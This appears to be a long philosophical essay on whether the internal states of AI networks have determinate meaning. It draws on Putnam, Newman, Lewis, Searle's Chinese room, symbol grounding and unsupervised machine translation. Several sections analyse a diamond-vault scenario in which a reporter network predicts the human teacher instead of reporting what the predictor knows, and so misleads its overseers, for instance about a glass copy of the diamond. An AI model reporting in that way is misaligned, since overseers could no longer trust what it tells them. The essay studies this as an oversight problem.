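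An overseer of a network who has only a reporter's answers is in the position Putnam described. A researcher who searches the activations for anything that satisfies a list of relations faces Newman's objection, as Hänni's use of Ramsification shows. According to *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), replacing a theory's theoretical terms with blanks leaves little more than the claim that the original theory fits the observations, plus a condition on the number of unobserved things. Hänni suggests restricting the search to features that the network has learned, to try to separate important candidates from trivial ones.

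### A diamond and some eggs

In a standard thought experiment in alignment research, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. One model, the *predictor*, forecasts what will happen in the vault if the system takes certain actions. A reporter reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" A human teacher supplies the answers used to train the reporter.

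One writer on alignment describes this training in terms of logic. The teacher's answers are a set of sentences, the predictor's internal representations are the domain, and the reporter provides an interpretation that links the two. Training is then a search for an interpretation that makes the teacher's answers true. On the intended interpretation, "diamond" refers to the predictor's representation of the diamond. But a search that rewards only true answers would give the same reward to an interpretation that maps "diamond" to the representation of some eggs, provided the other words were reinterpreted to match.

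This can happen even when the reporter is honest, which the writer assumes from the start. Honest here means that the reporter never changes a sentence's truth value after interpreting it. It can still interpret the sentence with the wrong dictionary. A human translator between two known languages can get corrections from speakers of both, but the reporter gets none from the predictor.

More training answers would rule out many of the wrong dictionaries. If "diamond" fits the eggs only because of a coincidence in the training data, further answers will eventually break the pattern. A wrong dictionary based on an exact symmetry between two parts of the predictor's model of the world could survive, although such symmetries are probably rare. Checking logical inferences would not help, since an interpretation that makes a set of sentences true also makes everything that follows from them true.

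The writer is more worried about a reporter that does not keep to one interpretation of the predictor. For each question, it could work out what the teacher would say, then build a new interpretation that makes that answer true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that such an interpretation exists for any consistent set of sentences, given a suitable domain, and logicians have procedures for constructing one. A penalty on computing time might encourage the reporter to reuse old interpretations, but would not easily force it to settle on just one. We would learn about the teacher from its answers, because the reporter would use the predictor only to build interpretations that fit them.

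### What a reporter has to compute

The permutation argument proves that alternative interpretations exist. It doesn't show whether a trained reporter would use one, but the vault helps to answer that.

Suppose that on one occasion the predictor forecasts that the diamond will stay in the vault and the eggs will stay in the kitchen. A reporter could interpret "diamond" as the eggs and "in the vault" as "in the kitchen", and it would correctly answer that the diamond is in the vault. On another occasion, the predictor forecasts that a thief will take the diamond while the eggs stay in the kitchen. If the reporter keeps the same interpretation, it will wrongly answer that the diamond is in the vault, and training will penalise it.

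To avoid this, the reporter would have to apply "in the vault" to the eggs exactly when the diamond is in the vault. The permutation proof guarantees that the phrase has such an extension. But unless something else in the predictor always changes along with the diamond, the reporter can work out that extension only by reading what the predictor represents about the diamond. The diamond's owner would then always get the right answer about the theft, even if "diamond" referred to eggs.

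A perfect permutation is therefore harmless to someone who only needs to know which whole sentences are true. It would matter to a researcher who wanted the individual dictionary entries, for instance to find the pattern for the diamond and change it. The more dangerous reporters match the teacher's answers during training but later give answers that differ from those of the intended interpretation, and permutations alone do not produce such reporters. These reporters are possible because the teacher can mark only a limited number of answers and may mark some of them wrongly. If the thief leaves a convincing glass copy and the teacher marks "The diamond is in the vault" as true, training rewards an interpretation on which "diamond" also covers glass copies.

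The logician's picture also treats the predictor as if it contained neat propositions, each either true or false. The writer who proposed it admits that this is an idealization, but doubts that the argument depends on it. That seems right at least for predicates that apply to each thing to some degree between 0 and 1. We can give π(x) the degree that x had before, and the proof works as it did for true and false.

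It is less clear what the things in the domain are, because nobody has divided a predictor's activations into objects. One pattern may respond to several bridges, as in the example from Claude 3 Sonnet, and information about one diamond may be spread over many patterns. This hardly matters for Putnam's argument, which works with any division into enough parts, and having several possible divisions only adds more interpretations. It matters more for the idea of an intended interpretation. If the predictor has no representation that corresponds to our word "diamond", the correct dictionary has no entry for it, and the overseers are looking for something that does not exist.

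The idealization also leaves out a practical limit. In logic, any set of things can be the extension of a predicate, even a set nobody could describe. A reporter, however, is a network of limited size that has to apply the same learned calculation to every set of activations. It could memorise a separate interpretation for each training example, but it would then have no interpretation for a new one. A procedure that builds a new interpretation for each example avoids this problem only if it can predict the teacher's answers, which also takes some learning.

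### Constraints that no sentence states

If true sentences are not enough to fix reference, many philosophers would look to causes. On a *causal theory of reference*, "cat" refers to cats partly because cats, not cherries, start the chains of events that lead people to use the word. For a network, we could check what in the input triggers a pattern, and require any interpretation of the pattern to fit what we find.

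Putnam had already considered this reply and thought it didn't help. A causal theory uses the word "causes", and we would also have to explain what fixes that word's reference. Adding the causal theory to our other beliefs only gives us a longer list of sentences, and a permutation still makes all of them true. Critics and defenders call this the claim that any proposed constraint is *just more theory*.

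Lewis, following Michael Devitt, replied that this confuses making our description of the constraint true with actually meeting the constraint. A permutation can make the description true by changing what "causes" refers to, but it doesn't change which things cause which. Timothy Bays makes the same point about the foundations of mathematics, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A philosopher who requires the models of set theory to have a certain property is describing which structures count as models, not just adding another sentence for those structures to satisfy.

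Lewis understood why the exchange tends to remain unresolved. Whenever a defender of determinate reference explains the constraint, the sceptic can ask what fixes the meaning of the explanation. The defender can only answer with more words, and the sceptic can ask the same question about those. But Lewis held that "truth is one thing, winning disputations another". The explanation might still be correct, with the meanings of its words fixed by the constraint it describes.

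For example, suppose a reporter's overseers worry that its dictionary is scrambled and ask, "By 'diamond', do you mean diamonds?" The answer will be yes under every permuted interpretation, because each one also changes the meanings of the words in the question. Putnam's objection is right here, since the overseers have only added another sentence to interpret. If they instead train the reporter with a penalty on its size, the penalty changes the reporter's weights whatever anyone means by "size", so the constraint doesn't depend on anything it says.

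Showing that a constraint could hold does not tell us which one does. Lewis was sure that human language had one, even if nobody could identify it, because he found it incredible that our words might refer to almost anything. His argument is harder to apply to a network's internal states, because we don't know in advance that a given pattern has a definite meaning in human terms.

Lewis's own candidate was *naturalness*. He thought that some ways of grouping things follow real similarities, and that words tend to refer to the more natural groups. Silver things form a more natural group than metal things, and metal things a more natural one than green things. Things that are "grue", Nelson Goodman's term for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise, form a less natural group still. The least natural groups are those whose members have nothing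 in common. For Lewis, the best interpretation balances making what we say true with assigning natural referents to our words.

For Lewis, the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Cats and pencils are less natural because defining them in terms of physics would take a long chain of definitions. A random assortment of objects is even less natural because it would take a far longer chain. Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy would remain. For instance, Quine's rabbit parts are hardly less natural than rabbits.

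Newman had dismissed a similar idea. He wrote that to call some relations important, we would have to count importance among the basic qualities of the world, which he thought absurd. Lewis, who credited Newman with anticipating Putnam's argument, was willing to accept real divisions in nature to avoid the paradox. Putnam called this talk of elite classes "medieval-sounding", which Lewis didn't see as a fault.

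A penalty on complexity in training looks like a practical version of naturalness. The child's "is Jamaican" takes longer to define in our vocabulary than our own does, because we have to undo the muddle about the sprinters before asking who is Jamaican. Similarly, a reporter that maps "diamond" to the eggs needs extra machinery to adjust all the other words. One worry is that simplicity depends on the vocabulary we start with, since our predicates would look complicated to someone who grew up with the child's. This is less of a problem for a network than for a language, because the reporter has to start from the predictor's activations, and researchers can measure how much computation it adds.

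But the simplest reporter may not be the intended one. If the teacher reasons simply, a reporter that predicts the teacher may be less complex than one that interprets the predictor. A complexity penalty also cannot choose between two equally simple interpretations. It gives us a reason to expect some mappings more than others, but how strong that reason is depends on what the predictor has learned and how the reporter has to read it.

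### Free and fixed relations

Newman objected only to claims that some relation or other has a certain pattern, without specifying which relation. If we already know which relation we are talking about, learning its pattern can be very informative. For example, if we know that four people form a circle of acquaintances, we know something about who has met whom. Newman concluded that Russell needed at least one relation that we know directly, and suggested *causal proximity*, roughly the relation between events that happen next to each other in space and time.

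*Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* argues that Russell already had what he needed to answer Newman, because he held that we perceive some relations. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, similarly separates two readings of the dispute. In the first, we replace every non-logical word in a theory with a blank, which leaves a claim about how many things there are. In the second, our knowledge singles out a particular structure. That knowledge is far from trivial, but it still doesn't tell us which object occupies which place.

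In the sprinter example, no sentence could at first distinguish the six interpretations. Now we add the relation "has a faster personal best than". Over 100 metres, Bolt's best time is faster than Powell's, and Powell's is faster than Gatlin's. If we can freely reinterpret the new phrase, each of the six interpretations can give it a matching extension, so all six remain possible. If the phrase has to keep its real extension, five of them are ruled out. The child's version, for example, would require Gatlin to have a faster best time than Bolt.

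Holding other relations fixed rules out fewer reinterpretations. Suppose we hold "comes from the same country as" fixed. Bolt and Powell are both Jamaican and Gatlin is American, so "Gatlin" must keep referring to Gatlin. But we can swap what "Bolt" and "Powell" refer to without making any true sentence about nationality false.

| Relation added to the sentences | Interpretations left if it is free | Interpretations left if it is fixed |
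|---|---|---|
| Comes from the same country as | 6 | 2 |
| Has a faster personal best than | 6 | 1 |

If a relation applies to two things in the same way, we cannot use it to distinguish them, even if we fix the relation's meaning. The same limit applies to whole systems that share a structure. A diagram of a small body circling a larger one could represent a planet and the sun or, on an old picture of the atom, an electron and a nucleus. Without labels, we cannot tell which from the arrangement alone.

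Researchers can measure some relations within a network instead of leaving them open to reinterpretation. They can measure how similar two patterns of activation are, or change one pattern and observe which others change. An interpretation that must preserve those measurements has far fewer ways to reassign meanings, and attempts to match two languages by structure alone depend on the same restriction. An overseer who sees only the reporter's answers has no such measurements. She can ask whether one representation resembles or affects another, but the answer is another sentence, in which "resembles" and "affects" can be reinterpreted as freely as "diamond".

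## Whether rules for handling symbols can amount to meaning

An overseer who has only a reporter's answers can do little except compare sentences with other sentences. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that this kind of work is never enough for understanding. While Putnam's permutations leave a set of sentences with too many possible meanings, Searle thought a computer's sentences have no meaning of their own, only the meaning people read into them.

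### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle imagined being locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers that convince them there is a Chinese speaker inside, though he doesn't understand a word. A computer running a program with the same rules would do nothing that he doesn't do, so Searle concluded that running the program would not make it understand Chinese either.

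The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the more general argument that Searle gave in 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal, or *syntactic*. They handle symbols by their shape.
2. Human minds have contents, or *semantics*. Thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax by itself is not semantics, and is not enough to produce it.
4. So programs by themselves are not enough to produce minds.

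The room is Searle's evidence for the premise that syntax is not enough for meaning. An outline of Searle's *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* treats that premise as a logical truth, because the same syntactic system admits infinitely many semantics. The three sprinters were a small example of this. But the premise leads to Searle's conclusion only if a running program has nothing besides its syntax that could favour one meaning over the others. Many critics deny that, because a running computer is a physical machine in which some states cause others. Chalmers parodied the argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

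According to another objection, the *systems reply*, the man does not understand Chinese, but the whole system might. That system includes the man, the rules, the stored symbols and his notes. Searle answered that he could memorise everything, do all the work in his head and leave the room, and he would still not know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" meant. Some philosophers, including Ned Block, replied that this would be more like having two people in one head, so the English speaker's ignorance would not prove that neither of them understood Chinese.

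An overseer who checks a network's internal representations for coherence has much the same job as the man in the Chinese room, so the man's understanding matters more here than the system's. If he knew from his rules which character works as "not", he could enforce the negation rule without knowing any other Chinese. He could reject thousands of contradictory answers this way and learn nothing about hamburgers. Even defenders of the systems reply agree that he doesn't understand Chinese. Likewise, the overseer might understand none of the network's symbols, even if the network understands all of them.

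### A dictionary and an octopus

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how symbols could have a meaning that does not depend on somebody reading them. He compared the task to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads to more symbols to look up, in a cycle Harnad called a merry-go-round.

Harnad thought that learning Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would be very hard, but perhaps not hopeless. Cryptologists have done something similar with ancient languages and secret codes, and he credited their success to their first language and their knowledge of the real world. Someone learning Chinese from the dictionary as a *first* language would have neither. He believed a purely symbolic computer program is in that position.

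The overseers of a network are more like the cryptologists, because they already speak a language and know a lot about the world. They may therefore be able to work out what the network's symbols mean even if Harnad is right that the symbols mean nothing to the network. This fits Christiano's claim that coherence would settle the meaning *in combination with* other knowledge about language. It also suggests that the commenter was right about how much depends on that other knowledge, since Harnad thought the task impossible without it.

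Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols to the senses. A system would keep copies of the shapes that horses cast on its sensors, so it could tell one horse from another. It would also learn which features separate horses from mules and donkeys, so it could name a horse when it saw one. It could then use these concepts to define others, such as a foal as a young horse. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that this ties one representation inside the system to another. We would still need to know what connects the sensory representations to horses.

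In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the problem to language models with a thought experiment. Two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything the messages are about, but it learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. Like a language model trained only on text, the octopus has had access only to the *form* of the messages, meaning the signals and their patterns.

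Bender and Koller expected the octopus to be exposed if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it could not give a sensible reply. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models in 2023 often gave plausible answers to such questions, so in their version the castaways might never notice the octopus. This makes the thought experiment harder to refute but less useful to an overseer, who can no longer expect a meaningless answer to sound wrong eventually. The octopus could pass every plausibility and consistency check, and people would still disagree about whether its messages meant anything.

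### Relations among concepts

One reply is that the octopus has learned more than it seems. According to *inferential-role semantics*, also called conceptual-role semantics, the meaning of an expression is its role in reasoning, which depends on its relations to other expressions. Piantadosi and Hill apply this view to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They ask us to imagine a country whose postage stamps are made of clear glass, too small to see, or larger than a house. We would still recognise these as stamps because of how they relate to letters and delivery. So a model that has learned that people put stamps on letters to get them delivered has learned an important part of what "stamp" means.

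The view is most attractive for concepts that nobody can point at. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives justice, prime numbers and quarks as examples, and notes that text is a good source for learning how such concepts relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill go further and claim that the right relations let you determine reference too. If that is true, a consistency check tests part of what makes up meaning, and enough of the right checks could in principle fix what every state means.

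To amount to meaning, rules for handling symbols would have to be much richer than the checks described so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a computer state that represents kiwis because it is connected to states for "bird" and "flightless". Those two connections fit emus and penguins just as well. Adding "nocturnal" and "from New Zealand" rules those out, but not the kakapo, a flightless parrot. This also assumes we already know which states stand for "bird" and "nocturnal". Rules of logic don't help much with this, because "angry", "tired" and "joking" in the French letter all obey the same ones. To tell these apart, an overseer would need other relations, such as that angry people tend to raise their voices and tired people tend to yawn.

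The view should work best for logical words, since "and" does not refer to anything. Its role consists of two rules. From "A" and "B" you may infer "A and B", and from "A and B" you may infer either part. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) still concludes that "and" has no meaning when a language model produces it. Some defenders of inferential roles let A and B stand for any well-formed sentences, whatever they mean. The man in the Chinese room could follow the rules in that form, so someone who agrees with Searle will not be persuaded that they give "and" its meaning.

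As with the backwards reading of the letter, an overseer can't tell from the inferences alone whether a state of the network marks sentences as true or as false, and so whether the network is joining them with "and" or with "or". She could find out from what the network does with the sentences, for instance whether it acts as if they were true, but she would then be relying on how the states affect behaviour as well as on how they relate to one another.

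A further problem is how to tell a mistake from a difference in meaning. If the meaning of "angry" is its whole role in the model's reasoning, a model with strange views about anger has a different concept, about which it may be entirely right, rather than false beliefs about anger. A coherent bluffer would then be telling the truth in its own language. Defenders of this view can avoid this by saying that only the central relations count towards meaning, so that someone can be wrong about the others. But consistency checks don't determine which relations are central to "angry".

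Piantadosi and Hill cite some evidence that models learn relations like ours, from work in which the distances between a network's representations of words match people's judgements of how similar the words are. But *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual-role theories traditionally also require sensitivity to inferences. Similarity is a much weaker relation than inference. "Hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences and may well have similar representations, but someone who infers from "the soup is hot" that the soup is cold doesn't understand either word.

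### Links to the world

The *robot reply* to Searle accepts that a computer shut in a room can't know what "hamburger" means, and proposes giving it a body with cameras and arms so that it can learn about hamburgers by seeing and handling them. Searle answered that a camera would only provide more symbols. The man in his Chinese room would receive digits along with the Chinese characters, and would not know that the digits came from a camera. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that meaning requires the right causal connection between a symbol and the world, and that a connection that runs through a man following instructions may be the wrong one. He admitted that nobody knew what the right one was.

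A model trained only on text cannot perceive the things it describes, but people can also refer to things they have never encountered. We can talk about the Andromeda galaxy because we belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Mandelkern and Linzen argued in 2024 that language models may inherit reference in much the same way, because they learn from that community's writing. On this view, reference depends little on coherence, so the word "Andromeda" in a model's answer can refer to the galaxy even if half of what the model says about it is wrong.

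This helps explain how the words a model writes can have meaning, but it helps less with the model's activations, because an internal representation isn't a word that people have used to talk to each other. If a model has learned something that people don't know, there may be no existing word from which its representation could inherit a reference.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's account applies directly to internal states. They distinguish several things that researchers call *grounding*. Relational grounding links words to other words, and sensorimotor grounding links them to sensory representations. Referential grounding links a representation to the thing in the world it is about, and they think only this kind answers the octopus argument. A state is referentially grounded if it carries information about the thing through suitable causal relations and has a history of selection that gave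 it the function of carrying that information.

The selection condition works as it does in biology. A heart makes noise as well as pumping blood, but pumping is its function because pumping helped our ancestors survive. A heart can therefore fail to perform its function. Similarly, if a state whose function is to track kiwis responds to a kakapo, it has misrepresented the bird. Training also selects, because it strengthens whatever helps the network score well. People write about kiwis partly because of kiwis, so a state can carry information about the birds even if the network has only seen text. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that language models can meet both conditions without cameras or bodies. In 2023 they thought the case was clearest for models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that they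 also allow for some grounding without it, in limited domains.

It is less obvious what training selects a state *for*. A network that predicts the next word is rewarded for predicting text correctly. A state that tracks kiwis helps with that, but so does a state that tracks what people write about kiwis, and in most of the training text the two go together. Human feedback changes what gets rewarded, but it doesn't always favour the state we want. In the vault example, a teacher who can't recognise a glass copy of the diamond rewards the reporter for saying that the diamond is there. If functions come from selection, the reporter may acquire a state whose function is to track what looks like a diamond to the teacher. That state would be grounded but have the wrong meaning for the overseers' purposes.

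Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is the only kind that matters here, but considers the problem unsolved. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Fred Dretske held that a state needs the right history of selection or learning to have meaning. He accepted that if lightning struck a swamp and happened to assemble a perfect copy of a person, the copy would have no beliefs. On his view, two networks with exactly the same weights, one trained and the other assembled by chance, could differ in meaning, although they would give the same answers to every question and have the same activations for every input. An inferential-role theorist would say that they mean the same thing. No consistency check could tell the two networks apart, so if the historical view is right, an overseer would have to know how a network came to be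 the way it is.

### The overseer's problem

A photograph of Alan Turing is of Turing even if the person looking at it thinks it shows someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to separate what something is about from what somebody takes it to be about. On many theories, the photograph gets its subject from the way the camera produced it, and an interpretation is a possibly wrong hypothesis about that subject. The encyclopedia's second example is a robot that produces the sentence "I am now in the clock-room". The sentence is about that robot because of how the robot's location led to it, but a listener could easily think it was about another robot.

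Suppose Searle is wrong and the pattern behind "qapla" does mean "a great success". Then there is a right answer for the overseers to find, but they haven't found it. They can use a theory of meaning to decide what kind of evidence to collect, such as evidence about the pattern's place in the network's reasoning, its causes, or its history. If they can't collect that evidence, they won't know what the pattern means.

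*Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what use grounding is if it is not evidence that a model understands language. It is quite useful to an overseer. She doesn't need to know whether the network understands diamonds as people do, as long as its state reliably stands for the diamond and she can find out that it does.

### Asking again in other words

In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. The same review describes Ellie Pavlick's view that people should ultimately settle the question empirically, by studying models' representations and not through thought experiments.

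Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, used consistency as a test of understanding. They started from Gottlob Frege's observation that "the morning star" and "the evening star" present the same planet in different ways. Someone who knows that both names refer to Venus should give the same answers about it whichever name you use. Likewise, a model that grasps meaning apart from form should give the same answer when a question is reworded or translated.

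The researchers tested a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023. They asked it a question in English, had it paraphrase the question or translate it into German, Italian, Dutch or Swedish, then asked it the new version and counted how often the two answers matched. Using the model's own translations was important because the model had produced them as equivalents of the original question. The researchers also asked the same English question twice to see how much the answers varied by chance.

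Some questions were very simple, such as what year a writer was born or which city a company has its headquarters in. The table gives the percentage of matching answers.

| Question | Same English question twice | English paraphrase | German | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic number, from position in the periodic table | 91.1 | 77.8 | 71.1 | 70.0 |
| Olympic 100 metres medallist | 90.5 | 82.4 | 80.4 | 83.8 |
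| Olympic downhill medallist | 88.9 | 61.5 | 76.9 | 59.8 |
| Writer's year of birth | 87.1 | 82.7 | 81.2 | 77.3 |
| Company headquarters | 97.4 | 91.2 | 89.4 | 84.8 |

Differences in accuracy can't explain the low agreement. On the downhill questions, the model was right 37.6% of the time with the original wording and 31.6% with the paraphrase. With those scores, up to 94% of the answers could have matched, but only 61.5% did. Results varied more on standard language benchmarks. When the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, its English and German answers agreed 51.2% of the time, compared with 96% when it saw the same English question twice. In a test of common-sense reasoning about causes, agreement was at least 85% in every version.

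Poor translation was not the main reason either. Native speakers judged the translated instructions mostly accurate, and when Ohmer and colleagues replaced the model's translations of the benchmark questions with existing reference translations, agreement fell in six cases out of seven. The model also tended to do better when the language matched the subject, for instance when asked about Dutch writers in Dutch. This match should not have mattered if the model had stored each fact independently of language.

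These results are now dated. The same researchers noticed that GPT-4 was much more accurate than the version of GPT-3.5 they tested at judging whether one sentence follows from another. In a later blog post about their own paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that models have become more capable, more multimodal and more often part of systems that use tools. But greater accuracy makes this test less informative, because a model that answers every question correctly in both languages is automatically consistent, even if it learned each language's answers separately.

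Ohmer and colleagues therefore looked at right and wrong answers separately. If a model outputs "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German when the correct answer is Rabat, it probably didn't learn the same mistake twice, so the match is better evidence of a shared representation than two correct answers would be. GPT-3.5 was always less consistent when it was wrong, which suggests that some of its agreement came from learning the right answer separately in each language.

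They accept that the test provides mainly negative evidence. A model that fails has no single stable answer behind the different forms, but one that passes may have learned each form separately. Even a shared state would show only that the English and German sentences go together, since a permuted interpretation could change what both refer to in the same way. Comparing right and wrong answers also requires someone to know which are which. Overseers know this for the capital of Morocco, but not for the questions about which they most need to know what a model means.

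## When shared structure is enough to match two languages

The best evidence that measured relations can rule out Putnam's permutations comes from translation. In 2017, researchers at Facebook compiled much of an English–Spanish dictionary from separate English and Spanish texts, without using any words paired with their translations. Christiano's Klingon model has the same kind of data, but people can check the English–Spanish results.

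### Lining up two vocabularies

The method uses *word vectors*, also called embeddings. A program reads a large amount of text and gives each word a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Words used in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", get similar lists. Each list can be treated as a point in a 300-dimensional space, so the vocabulary forms a cloud of points.

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the clouds for different languages have similar shapes, even for English and Vietnamese. They used 5,000 words with known translations to learn a mapping from one cloud to the other. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, did without the known translations. For English and Spanish, their method works like this:

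1. Train the word vectors for each language separately, on that language's Wikipedia. At this point the 17th number in an English vector has nothing to do with the 17th number in a Spanish one.
2. Look for a rotation W that lays the English cloud over the Spanish cloud. A second network, the discriminator, receives a vector and guesses whether it is Spanish or rotated English. Training adjusts W until the discriminator can no longer tell.
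3. Among the most common words, find pairs in which each word is the other's nearest neighbour, and treat these as a provisional dictionary. If the columns of X and Y are the vectors of the paired words, the best rotation is the one that makes ‖WX − Y‖ as small as possible, and an exact formula gives it.
4. Translate any English word as the Spanish word closest to it after the rotation. Some words are close to a great many others and would come up too often, so the score for a pair is twice its similarity minus each word's average similarity to its nearest neighbours in the other language.

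A rotation leaves every distance within the cloud of English word vectors unchanged, so it cannot move "cat" to where "cherry" was without moving the rest of the vocabulary. A permutation, by contrast, can reassign words one at a time.

For each language, Conneau and colleagues tested the program on 1,500 English words, with 200,000 possible translations to choose from. The table gives the percentage of words for which the program's first choice was correct.

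| From English to | With 5,000 known translations | With none |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| French | 81.1 | 82.3 |
| German | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Russian | 51.7 | 44.0 |
| Chinese | 42.7 | 32.5 |
| Esperanto | 29.3 | 28.2 |

For the western European languages, a dictionary gave no advantage, and the choice of texts mattered more. Between English and Italian, the version with known translations was right 44.9% of the time with vectors trained on general web pages and 63.7% with vectors trained on Wikipedia. Conneau and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the texts, probably because Wikipedia uses words in similar combinations in both languages.

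### From words to sentences

Translating word by word gives clumsy results. For example, the Esperanto word "mi" ("I") came out as "sorry". *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (Lample, Conneau and colleagues, 2017) used such rough translations as a starting point for training a network to translate whole sentences.

The network first had to learn what fluent sentences look like, so the researchers damaged real sentences by dropping about one word in ten and moving the others up to three places, and trained it to repair them. They combined this with *back-translation*, in which the current system turns a real French sentence, such as "le chat dort", into poor English, perhaps "the cat sleeping", and is then trained to recover the French. The English may be wrong, but the target French is always real, so the translations into French improve. The researchers did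 the same in the other direction and repeated the cycle, each time with better translations to learn from.

Back-translation checks consistency by translating a sentence into another language and back to see whether it returns unchanged. A wrong translator can pass this check by turning the French "chat" (cat) into "dog" and "dog" back into "chat". Knowing what fluent English looks like helps expose the error, because "the dog purred" is an unlikely sentence. But this works only because people write different things about dogs and cats.

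*Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Lample, Ott and colleagues, 2018) called the task ill-posed because there are many possible ways to pair the sentences of two languages. The researchers relied on the initial dictionary to start the system near the right pairing. In the 2017 experiments, the round-trip score correlated with translation quality, so researchers could use it to choose between versions of the system. This is encouraging for Christiano's side of the argument, although all those versions had started from a roughly correct dictionary.

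Results improved quickly, as measured by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. The 2017 system scored 15.1 on a standard test of English and French, about as well as a similar system trained on 100,000 translated sentence pairs. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues, 2017) reported 15.56 from French to English with a similar method. The 2018 system scored 28.1. Researchers later moved away from aligned word vectors, and *A Call for More Rigor in Unsupervised Cross-lingual Learning* (2020) cites strong results from networks first trained on many languages together.

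### Four words and a symmetry

A small made-up example shows why this can work and how it can fail. Suppose we have four English words and four words from an unknown language. We know only how similar each word is to the others in its own language, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| English pair | Similarity | Unknown pair | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, right | 0.9 | dun, mok | 0.9 |
| right, hand | 0.6 | dun, tia | 0.6 |
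| left, hand | 0.5 | mok, tia | 0.5 |
| left, road | 0.4 | mok, sel | 0.4 |
| right, road | 0.4 | dun, sel | 0.4 |
| hand, road | 0.1 | sel, tia | 0.1 |

There are 24 ways to match the words, and only one of them preserves all six numbers. "Dun" and "mok" must be "left" and "right" in some order, because no other pair scores 0.9. "Tia" has a score of 0.6 and "road" does not, so "tia" must be "hand". "Dun" scores 0.6 with "tia", as "right" does with "hand", so "dun" means "right".

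"Right" might be closer to "hand" because most people are right-handed and write about it. If they didn't, "left" and "right" might both score 0.5 with "hand", in both languages. We could then swap "left" and "right" without changing any number in the table. Two of the 24 matchings would fit, and one of them would translate "left" as "right" and "right" as "left".

An *automorphism* is a rearrangement of the words that leaves all their similarities unchanged. If s(a, b) is the similarity of words a and b, a permutation π is an automorphism when s(π(a), π(b)) = s(a, b) for every pair. Leaving every word in place always qualifies. If at least one matching fits two languages exactly, the number of matchings that fit equals the number of automorphisms. Applying an automorphism and then a matching that fits gives a matching that also fits, and any two matchings that fit differ by an automorphism.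 Structure therefore determines the whole dictionary only if no automorphism moves any word. In Putnam's argument no relation is fixed, so every permutation is an automorphism.

Adding words helps only if the new words relate differently to the ones we might confuse. "Shoe" wouldn't separate "left" from "right", but "heart" might. A large vocabulary probably contains enough such words to break most symmetries. *A Survey of Embedding Space Alignment Methods for Language and Knowledge Graphs* (2020) describes a practical method that builds its first dictionary from tables like this one, with a score for every pair of words within each language.

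But real scores never agree exactly, so a program has to look for the best fit. Suppose "right" and "left" score 0.60 and 0.50 with "hand" in English, but their translations score 0.52 and 0.55 in the other language. The best fit then wrongly matches "right" with the word for "left", even though neither language has an exact symmetry.

### Distant languages and mismatched texts

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested how similar real languages are in structure. They took ten random samples of common English nouns with their Spanish translations and linked each word to its nearest neighbours in its own language. The English and Spanish graphs had the same shape in only one of the ten samples, so even closely related languages match only approximately.

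They then ran Conneau and colleagues' method on languages the original experiments left out. For comparison, they also ran a version that starts from words spelled the same in both languages. The table shows the percentage of correct translations.

| From English to | No known translations | Starting from identical spellings |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 |
| Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 |
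| Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 |
| Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 |

A much larger collection of Finnish text, with 1.7 billion words, did not help. The method could fail even for Spanish, which the researchers tested with text from parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents. It worked when the English and Spanish texts came from the same source, but performance was close to zero when they came from different ones. Performance also dropped from 81.9% to zero when the researchers computed the Spanish vectors with a different algorithm from the English ones.

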